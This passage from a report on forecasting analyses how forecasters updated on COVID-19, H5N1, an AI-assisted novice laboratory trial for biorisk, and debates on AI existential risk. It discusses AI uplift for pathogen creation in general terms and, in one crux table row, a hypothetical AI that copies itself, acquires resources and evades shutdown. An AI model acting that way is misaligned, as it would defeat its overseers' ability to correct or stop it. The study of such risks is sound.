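| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

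The public greatly overestimated how deadly the virus was and greatly underestimated how widespread it was. If fear had raised all their estimates, people would have overestimated infections too. Daily news reports of official counts may explain both errors. The counts missed most mild infections, which made the epidemic look smaller and each case look more dangerous. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done better on death rates simply because they knew of early scientific estimates.

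Members of the public who scored well on a numeracy test did only a little better than the rest, with 10% to 27% of their ranges containing the outcome. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, so they may not represent the scientists who advised the government. Everyone gave a best guess before giving a range, which may have made the ranges too narrow.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate epidemics. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" forecasts were too high. A forecaster who extends a growth curve will overshoot if people change their behaviour or governments contain the disease. In mid-March 2020, members of the public in Germany forecast too few deaths from COVID-19, and the death toll passed their median forecast for the whole year 16 days later.

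### Forecasting platforms from January to March 2020

On 19 January 2020, Metaculus asked how many people would catch the virus before 2021, on a scale that stopped at 100,000. When the question closed on 10 February, the site's forecasters gave a 79% chance that the total would exceed 100,000.

That forecast fitted the epidemiological evidence. On the same day, Fortune (2020) reported modelling by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski and colleagues that implied about 500,000 infections in Wuhan, where officials had counted 16,902 cases. The forecasters made their prediction before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, but the WHO's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January could also have influenced them.

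Metaculus replaced its first question with one whose scale went up to a billion. The median forecast was 331 million when the new question closed on 28 March, and the question eventually resolved above a billion.

The superforecasters did worse on a question about reported cases. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the team that won the IARPA tournament, asked them how many cases the WHO would have reported by 20 March. On 20 February they gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000, and the Winton Centre's *New blog* notes that they saw no reason to revise this two weeks later. In early March they were 96% confident that the total would be between 100,000 and 200,000. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that on 13 March their confidence had fallen to 86%, and the chance of more than 200,000 had "surged to 13%" following the WHO's pandemic declaration. Good Judgment Open's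 *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) records that the count passed 200,000 by 19 March.

The rise from 3% to 13% looks like a response to the WHO's declaration, but new cases also rose that week, from about 5,000 to 7,000 a day, and numbers published weekly can't separate the two effects. The rise implies a likelihood ratio of 4.8, far more than the declaration alone would justify, since the WHO was describing a spread that anyone could already see in its daily reports.

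The superforecasters should have shifted their forecasts further. Eurasia Group extended the recent daily increase in a straight line and got about 190,000 cases by 20 March, though it warned that growth could speed up. It would have been better to treat China, where the epidemic had nearly stopped at about 81,000 cases, separately from the rest of the world. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China will be reported* (2020) gives 9,170 cases outside China on 2 March. By 12 March there were about 44,000. If those cases kept growing at the same percentage rate, the world total would reach about 237,000 by 20 March. If the declaration did prompt the superforecasters to look again, the attention it attracted partly corrected their error.

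The forecasters had taken the outbreak into account before the declaration. On 6 March, Eurasia Group reported that the forecasters' estimate of the chance that the euro area would avoid a quarter of negative growth before the end of 2020 had fallen from 78% in early February to 51%. They may have understood the outbreak's effect on the economy better than the mathematics of its spread.

In June, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) counted the case forecast as a success because the world had reached 200,000 cases only a day before the deadline. The forecast was close as an estimate of the number of cases but poor as a probability forecast, with a Brier score of about 1.5 on 13 March, where 2 is the worst possible.

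The people who wrote the questions also underestimated exponential growth. On 21 February Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, asked how many people would have died by 1 June, with "more than 5,500" as the top answer. Deaths passed that number on 15 March. Investors were slow to react too. The US stock market reached a record high on 12 February and did not start to fall sharply until mid-March, when the press also became much more alarmed.

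*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* argues that the pandemic was hard to predict and that the worse failure was in deciding what to do. It argues that in February, even a 10% chance of a global disaster would have justified preparing for one, but most people were waiting for proof.

### Whether the fear lasted

If the memory of COVID-19 inflated later forecasts, the estimated chance of another pandemic should have jumped after 2020 and then fallen as the memory faded. The best test would be to ask the same panel the same question before 2020, soon afterwards and several years later, but nobody appears to have done this.

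A simple count shows roughly how much a forecast should have moved. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. That is four in the 102 years from 1918 through 2019, or 3.9% a year. Adding COVID-19 makes five in 103 years, or 4.9%, and five more years without a new pandemic lower the rate to 4.6%. This count treats mild and severe pandemics alike, but it suggests that one more pandemic should raise the yearly forecast by only about a quarter.

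The few later forecasts that can be compared with this count are not obviously inflated. One forecaster quoted in *Bird Flu*, an article about the outbreaks in poultry and cattle, started from a 4% yearly chance of an influenza pandemic, about what a forecaster would have calculated in 2019.

The World Economic Forum's annual survey of business leaders, officials and academics goes back further. It asks how concerned they are about various risks:

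| Report | Rank of infectious diseases |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 1st by impact |
| 2015 | 2nd by impact |
| January 2020 | 10th by impact |
| 2021 | 1st by impact |
| 2025 | 27th by severity over the next two years |
| 2026 | 27th by severity over the next two years |

The 2015 rank, which followed an Ebola outbreak, comes from GARP, an association of risk managers. The ranks for 2006, 2020 and 2021 come from Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). GARP says that infectious diseases missed the top ten in January 2020. By either account, concern was fairly low just as COVID-19 began to spread.

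Ranking infectious diseases first for impact in 2021 was not an overreaction, because the pandemic was still going on. Respondents ranked likelihood separately, and in the list of most likely risks reported by edie, a news site, infectious diseases came after extreme weather, climate action failure and environmental damage.

The later fall is harder to interpret. Vaccines and immunity had made COVID-19 less dangerous, which is a good reason to worry less about disease over the next two years. But a risk can also fall in a ranking because others have risen. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked conflict over trade and other economic weapons first, up eight places. These rankings do not record probabilities, and the earlier and later ones are hard to compare because the measure changed from impact to severity over two years. Still, they give little sign that fear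 of pandemics lingered. Concern appears to have risen during outbreaks and fallen between them, while the rate at which new pandemics begin barely changed.

### Bird flu, a scare without a pandemic

H5N1 bird flu tests forecasters in the opposite way to early COVID-19, because it received heavy coverage although it had not been shown to spread easily between people. Poultry farmers had caught it occasionally since 1997. In 2024 it spread among American dairy cattle, and by December it had reached hundreds of farms and infected dozens of people in North America. In some of those people, the virus had mutations that made it better suited to humans. Science's *Why hasn't the bird flu pandemic started?* (2024) reported that some scientists feared a major outbreak was imminent, while others thought the virus remained unpredictable.

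The spread of H5N1 in cattle was evidence of a greater pandemic risk. *H5N1*, a review of the outbreak by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that each human infection gives the virus another chance to adapt, especially if the person also has ordinary flu, because the two viruses can exchange genes. They can also do so in pigs, where H5N1 appeared in October 2024. But a pandemic requires sustained spread between people, so evidence of that should change a forecast far more than another infected herd should.

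Most published forecasts stayed low. In January 2025 Alexander (2025) gave a 5% chance that H5N1 would start a sustained human pandemic within a year, and about a 7% chance that such a pandemic would be at least ten times as bad as seasonal flu. Together these imply about a 0.35% chance of a disaster on that scale. Forecasters in *Bird Flu* gave 3.5% to 4% for a pandemic by the end of 2025. One forecaster said that finding untraceable H5N1 cases in random hospital screenings would "massively increase the probability". When forecasters say in advance what evidence would change their forecasts, it is easier to check later whether they followed it.

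Metaculus forecasters also distinguished between human cases and human transmission. When the question about any reported spread between people before 2025 closed, they gave a 1% chance, though by then the deadline had arrived. On the same question for 2026, they gave 5% at one point, when they expected 128 human cases in the United States over 2024 and 2025, and 2% at another, when they expected 78. The chance of transmission was lower when they expected fewer cases, as it should be, though the approaching deadline could also have lowered it. They still saw some danger, since Metaculus also showed a 66% chance that the WHO would declare an international emergency over avian flu before 2030.

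Bettors were much more worried. On 30 December 2024, the prediction market Kalshi (2024) reported prices that implied about a one in three chance of an H5N1 pandemic in 2025. Attention to H5N1 may have attracted people willing to overpay for a dramatic outcome, or the contract may have defined a pandemic more loosely. The same market's central forecast was fewer than 2,000 US infections.

No H5N1 pandemic came in 2025, and Metaculus resolved its transmission question as "no". That outcome was only 1.4 times as likely under Alexander's 5% as under Kalshi's one in three, so it is weak evidence about which forecast was better. The alarming coverage continued anyway. Science Focus' *'It's completely out of control'* (2026) reported warnings of a pandemic in 2026.

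The low forecasts suggest that most forecasters did not mistake news coverage of bird flu for evidence of transmission. However, no evidence emerged during the scare that should have produced a large update, so a forecaster who was slow to change any forecast would also have looked sensible. The same slowness would have produced poor forecasts in February 2020.

### From weeks to decades

Forecasting next week's cases accurately is weak evidence that someone can forecast pandemics decades ahead. Even within the 13 expert surveys, skill did not carry over reliably. McAndrew and Reich gave more weight to experts who had done well earlier, but this did not significantly improve the combined forecast.

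Which group was more accurate could also depend on how far ahead they were forecasting. On US cases by 3 May 2020, Metaculus gave the correct range a 43% chance, and the expert panel 27%. But in the next week's survey, the experts' median forecast of deaths by the end of the year was 256,000, which was closer to the outcome than Metaculus's 197,000. Those are only two questions, but the type of outcome also matters in larger comparisons. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two studies in which people's combined forecasts beat mathematical models on COVID-19 cases but did worse than a combination of models on deaths.

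Forecasting next week's cases means judging how fast an existing outbreak is growing, while forecasting the next 20 years mostly means judging the chance of outbreaks that have not started. That chance depends on how often animal viruses adapt to people, how often laboratories have accidents and whether AI makes it easier to create a dangerous pathogen, none of which is measured daily.

Long-range forecasters also have much less new evidence to react to. Alexander gave a 5% chance of an H5N1 pandemic within one year and a 50% chance within 20 years. If he learned nothing else, a year without a pandemic should have lowered his forecast for the remaining 19 years only to about 47%. By contrast, reported US COVID-19 cases quadrupled in the last full week of March 2020.

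## Biological-risk forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

Researchers have used a written virology exam and an eight-week laboratory trial to test whether AI could help people create a dangerous pathogen. Forecasters predicted the results of both in advance, and after the trial, 65 forecasters revisited their probabilities of a man-made outbreak. No other catastrophe forecast has come this close to a controlled test of how forecasters respond to new evidence.

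### What experts said a test result would mean

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

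The researchers then described 13 things that AI might be able to do in the first quarter of 2026, and asked how each would change the forecast. The experts' median rose to 1.5% for several of them, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

The 0.3% and 1.5% figures are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to match the virologists so soon. By the averaging rule, a 20% chance of AI matching them by early 2026 would contribute 20% of 1.5%, which is the entire 0.3%, leaving no risk if AI fell short. With a 5% chance, the forecast risk if AI fell short would be a more sensible 0.24%.

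Most respondents did think it unlikely, and expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. A few months later, in April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

In July TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had answered a hypothetical question rather than one about an existing model, and they might not have raised their forecasts to 1.5% on hearing about o3. An expert who expected AI to match virologists in the 2030s probably pictured a system that was also much better at everything else. A model passing that early is partly evidence that the exam was easier for AI than the experts had assumed.

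The 1.5% was also a rough number. When the researchers asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It should have been higher than the 1.5% for a good exam score, because making a virus is a much more direct step towards an epidemic. The difference and the samples were both small, but the experts don't seem to have distinguished finely between alarming capabilities.

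The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their forecasts had risen as they said they would. No results from such a survey appear to have been published.

### Novices in a laboratory

A good exam score doesn't show that AI can help a beginner do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

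Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five standard molecular biology tasks, using low-risk materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three "core" tasks, which together resemble the process of producing a virus. The scientists who graded the work did not know which group it came from.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also gives the success rates Active Site assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

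| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four. Five people succeeded in the internet group.

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the outcome, mostly because they overestimated how novices would do without AI. They thought nearly a third could complete the core tasks unaided. They expected AI to raise that success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be partly chance.

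Forecasters expected AI to match experts on the virology exam later than it did, and then expected too much of it in the laboratory, so their errors do not show a consistent bias towards alarm. Some of them may have raised their expectations for the trial because the exam had surprised them, but nobody tested this.

### How strong the evidence was

A result that surprises forecasters isn't necessarily strong evidence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

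In the trial, four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it. This result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, and nearly 40 times as probable as if it multiplies the rate by five. These comparisons use whichever success rate without AI best fits each assumption. A forecaster who had taken a fivefold benefit seriously should therefore have almost abandoned the idea, while one who expected a doubling should have become only moderately more doubtful.

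Other results from the trial favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the trial did not show that AI was useless to beginners, though a forecaster might have concluded that from the headline figures of 5.2% and 6.6% alone.

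The participants' opinions about AI's usefulness diverged. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Those who had used the models were responding to experience, which the others lacked and so had to rely on their beliefs about AI.

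The trial also tested only mid-2025 models, and participants had four hours of training in using them. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said it was still unclear whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does in the real world.

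### How the outbreak forecasts changed

In the first survey, the institute had also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. It asked them again three months later, after telling them the trial's result. Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 replied.

| Change in outbreak forecast | All 65 who answered again | The 15 who had best predicted the trial |
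|---|---|---|
| Lowered it | 26 | 6 |
| Left it unchanged | 30 | 8 |
| Raised it | 9 | 1 |
| Median before | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Median after | 0.2% | 0.10% |

The same people gave forecasts before and after, so new respondents can't explain the change. The question was about a fixed year that had not yet begun, so the passing of three months should not have lowered the forecast. The researchers told everyone the result directly, so forecasters did not have to rely on news coverage to learn it.

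Of the 35 people who changed their forecasts, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The size of the fall in the median is less certain. Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in their main text and 0.2% in a footnote. With numbers this small, rounding or a few missing respondents could change the median by as much as the trial did.

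Respondents saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, and their second answers were much closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Someone who said 0.005% and then saw that the typical answer was 60 times higher might reasonably raise their forecast, even after a reassuring trial. That could explain some of the nine increases, and some people who started above 1% may have lowered their forecasts for the same reason.

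Seeing other people's forecasts is a less likely explanation for the fall in the median. If everyone had moved part of the way towards the median of 0.3%, it would not have changed. However, it could have fallen if respondents gave more weight to the lower forecasts, for instance because they trusted the people who made them. The institute would have had to show some respondents only the trial's result and others only the forecasts to separate the two influences.

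Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, 40% lowered their outbreak forecasts, the same share as in the whole group, and their median forecast fell slightly more in proportion. They had been less surprised by the result, so their forecasts should have changed less if surprise caused the whole fall. This is a reason to doubt that explanation, though 15 people are too few to prove anything, and even good predictors may have expected AI to help more than it did.

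### Was the change too small?

The institute also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median outbreak forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, multiplying the odds by 2.3. The real trial's results divided the odds by 1.5, so good news changed the forecasts less than the forecasters expected bad news to.

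This difference could be reasonable. The median forecasts for the 2025 trial implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, so a fivefold benefit would have been a bigger surprise than no clear benefit. A small risk also has more room to rise than to fall. The institute's question covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and attacks by trained scientists as well as by beginners. Suppose a forecaster who said 0.3% thought that beginners using AI accounted for a tenth of the risk. Proof that AI was no use to beginners would lower the forecast only to 0.27%, which many people would still report as 0.3%. So the 30 people who did not change their forecasts were not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

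Laboratory skill is also only one thing an attacker needs. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group would deliberately cause an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of capable people by the share who would try, the share whom nobody would stop, and the chance that the disease would spread. He put the risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The median estimates from 11 reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. These increases are much larger than the one from 0.3% to 0.7%, but the model leaves out accidents and assumes AI helps with planning as well as laboratory work.

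A better check is to compare the actual change with the respondents' own hypothetical answers:

| Share of novices who succeed in the imagined trial | Median outbreak forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The three forecasts lie almost on a straight line, which starts at 0.2% if no novice succeeds and rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who do. Someone who expected 27% of the AI group to succeed should therefore have started with an outbreak forecast of about 0.7% and lowered it to 0.3% on learning that only 5% had. The median respondent's forecast instead fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

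By this standard the change was too small, but the final forecast was, if anything, too low, since the line gives 0.2% when no novice succeeds. The inconsistency is mostly in the starting forecast. Respondents expected many novices to succeed, yet gave an outbreak probability that would fit only if few did. They may not have connected the two questions until the institute asked them to. This calculation uses rounded medians, which may come from different people for different questions, and assumes that a trial in 2025 means the same as one in 2026.

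The forecasts did change selectively. The institute also asked how likely novices were to complete a full virus-making process over several months, a question the trial addresses much more directly than the likelihood of outbreaks. Parry and colleagues report that forecasts on that question fell considerably more than the outbreak forecasts. Forecasters who had merely become more relaxed about AI and biology might have lowered both by the same proportion.

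The respondents may have reacted too much to the trial on the question most closely related to it. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and half of the answers were between 6% and 7.5%. The median for 2030 was 11%. One extra success among 77 people changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the first trial could easily have produced a result twice as high. Hong and colleagues also expected both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. A rise of four points in four years is slow for a technology that had just reached a virology milestone at least five years earlier than most forecasters expected.

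### The missing rise to 1.5%

The experts surveyed in early 2025 said that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched top virologists. A model matched them in April. Yet when the institute surveyed the second panel later that year, before the panel learned the trial's result, the median estimate of yearly risk was still 0.3%. If the same people had given both answers, this would look like a serious failure to update.

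| | Survey of early 2025 | Surveys before and after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters |
| Outbreak in 2028 | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage |
| Median forecast | 0.3% (experts) | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
| Condition | AI matches top virologists on a written exam | AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed in a laboratory |
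| Median if the condition is met | 1.5% (experts) | 0.7% |

The two panels had different members. The second may have had a baseline of 0.1% before the exam result, in which case 0.3% would already include a threefold increase. Or its members may never have thought the exam important. Nobody asked them for a forecast before April 2025, so neither possibility can be checked.

Some differences between the surveys make the lack of a rise harder to explain. The second question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage, so its answers should have been slightly higher. The second panel had a larger share of generalists, but that doesn't explain much, since generalists and experts had given similar answers in the first survey.

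Safeguards could account for part of it. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the first panel's median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By summer 2025 some AI companies had added protections, but TIME reported that the law still did not require screening. A forecaster who knew about the exam result but expected both measures by 2028 could still have forecast a risk close to 0.3%.

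Forecasters may also have come to interpret the exam differently. By the second survey, they could see that models with expert-level scores were already in wide use and no epidemic had followed. A few months without an epidemic are very weak evidence about a yearly risk of 1.5%, but they may have made it easier to think of the exam as one more benchmark that AI had passed.

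## AI-risk forecasts under argument: tournaments and debates

The biosecurity forecasters could learn the result of a trial, but no comparable experiment can show whether advanced AI would destroy humanity. People who forecast that risk therefore rely heavily on arguments. Researchers have twice brought together forecasters who disagreed about the risk and paid them to spend months on it. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began.

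### How the tournament worked

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes too slowly. The XPT, which opened three months later, therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked for explanations good enough to change other people's views.

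The 169 participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they compared reasons and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

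These were the final medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% (all experts) | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |

The experts' median forecast was only twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe, but nearly six times as high for AI catastrophe and eight times as high for AI extinction.

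Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. In theory it should have, because the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they have different private information. Each would treat the other's number as evidence and revise until the two matched. If an expert still says 12% and a superforecaster still says 2%, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them distrusts the other's reasoning or is making a mistake.

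But the discussion may have been too limited to test this. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described hastily written notes and teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. One, who had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, said replies often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning behind a forecast had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever change minds on such complicated subjects.

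According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the moderate experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have stayed high even while some individuals lowered their forecasts. Measuring how far anyone moved therefore requires a matched panel of people who finished all four stages.

### Eight weeks of closer argument

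In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project to see whether better discussion would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, had recommended most of the concerned participants.

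Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read a set of essays arguing that AI is dangerous and could question specialists from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

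| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised forecast | Lowered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |

One more sceptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typing error. The sceptics' median rose, but their average fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is hard to say that they became more worried as a group.

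In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other had, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and the sceptics knew the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to control a machine more capable than people.

### What the news did to the debate

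OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. The project began on 1 April, so the starting forecasts already included any effect of the release or the letter, and comparing them with the final forecasts can't show that effect.

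The sceptics' earlier forecasts allow a rough check of whether GPT-4 and the letter changed their views. All 11 put extinction below 1% in 2022, and in April 2023 nine were still below 1% on a broader question that also counted permanent collapse. So GPT-4 and the letter had not brought most of them close to the concerned group's forecasts. This check would miss smaller changes, such as a sceptic doubling from 0.05% to 0.1%.

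News during the project unexpectedly lowered some forecasts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said that governments, the public or AI leaders were taking the danger more seriously, or that regulation now looked likely. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had just signed a public statement about the risk. That divides the odds by 3.5, which is a large change for a statement and a few months of changing opinion.

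The concerned group's forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and these three people account for 38 of them. The group's median fell from 25% to 20% only because one participant lowered a forecast of 25%, and that participant's reason was that the recent reaction had exceeded expectations. The drop in the median is the most quoted sign that the debate brought the sides closer, but it probably had little to do with the debate.

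Some sceptics drew other conclusions from the same events. One raised a forecast partly because Geoffrey Hinton and others who had helped develop AI were worried. Another lowered a forecast because tighter regulation seemed likely to restrict openly shared AI research and slow progress. A public warning can be evidence both that the danger is greater than people thought and that society will do something about it, so looking only for higher forecasts after a warning would miss some of its effect.

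Participants reported their own reasons, and people don't always know what changed their minds. The project had no control group of similar people who followed the news for two months without debating, which would have helped separate the effect of the debates from that of the news.

### What each side said would change its mind

Participants also looked for "cruxes", developments before 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions. METR was then called ARC Evals. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

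| Development by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The XPT's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
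| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Governments enforce an international pause in AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |

The sceptics would respond most to demonstrations. A finding by METR that AI could survive on its own would multiply their forecast by ten. A theoretical solution to alignment would leave their forecast unchanged, though it would nearly end the concerned group's worries. The sceptics would also respond little to some of the achievements that attract the most attention. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic's forecast would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The answers to six of the questions, including whether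 economic growth would speed up, would make no difference to the median person on either side.

No single development would resolve much of the disagreement. The METR question would resolve the most, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on a typical pair of opponents, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, initially put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, who was more concerned, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap between them. If it didn't, Blake's would stay at about 0.20% and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. On average, the answer would remove about 5% of their disagreement, mostly because Yael would be less concerned if METR didn't find the abilities.

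Expected updates are small partly because of arithmetic. Under the averaging rule, someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. One sceptic used the same reasoning during the project. This participant told an opponent that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing the sceptic's forecast, almost certainly upwards, then concluded that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

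These conditional forecasts are also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI events, they said the events would raise their median forecast to 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, the figure was 17%, lower than their ordinary forecast. Some may have decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting in time. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet one person halved their forecast within weeks because of public and political attention. It is therefore uncertain how well forecasters can predict what will persuade them.

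### Why so little changed

Different starting assumptions are enough to keep two rational people in disagreement. Most sceptics imagined a long series of things that would all have to go wrong. If extinction requires six steps, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.07%. Several concerned participants instead asked what would have to go right. If survival requires three successes with a 90% chance each, the probability of catastrophe is 27%. Neither calculation is obviously unreasonable, and their results differ about as much as the two groups' forecasts.

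An argument that both sides found equally strong wouldn't close that gap either. Suppose everyone agreed that a new argument had a likelihood ratio of 10. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 77%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have tripled in percentage points.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing and about what counts as a catastrophe. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. But the concerned participants' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered a wider range of disasters, including halving the population or making most people miserable, the concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6%. Over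 the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Their final median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. Several sceptics considered even the low risk they forecast far too high.

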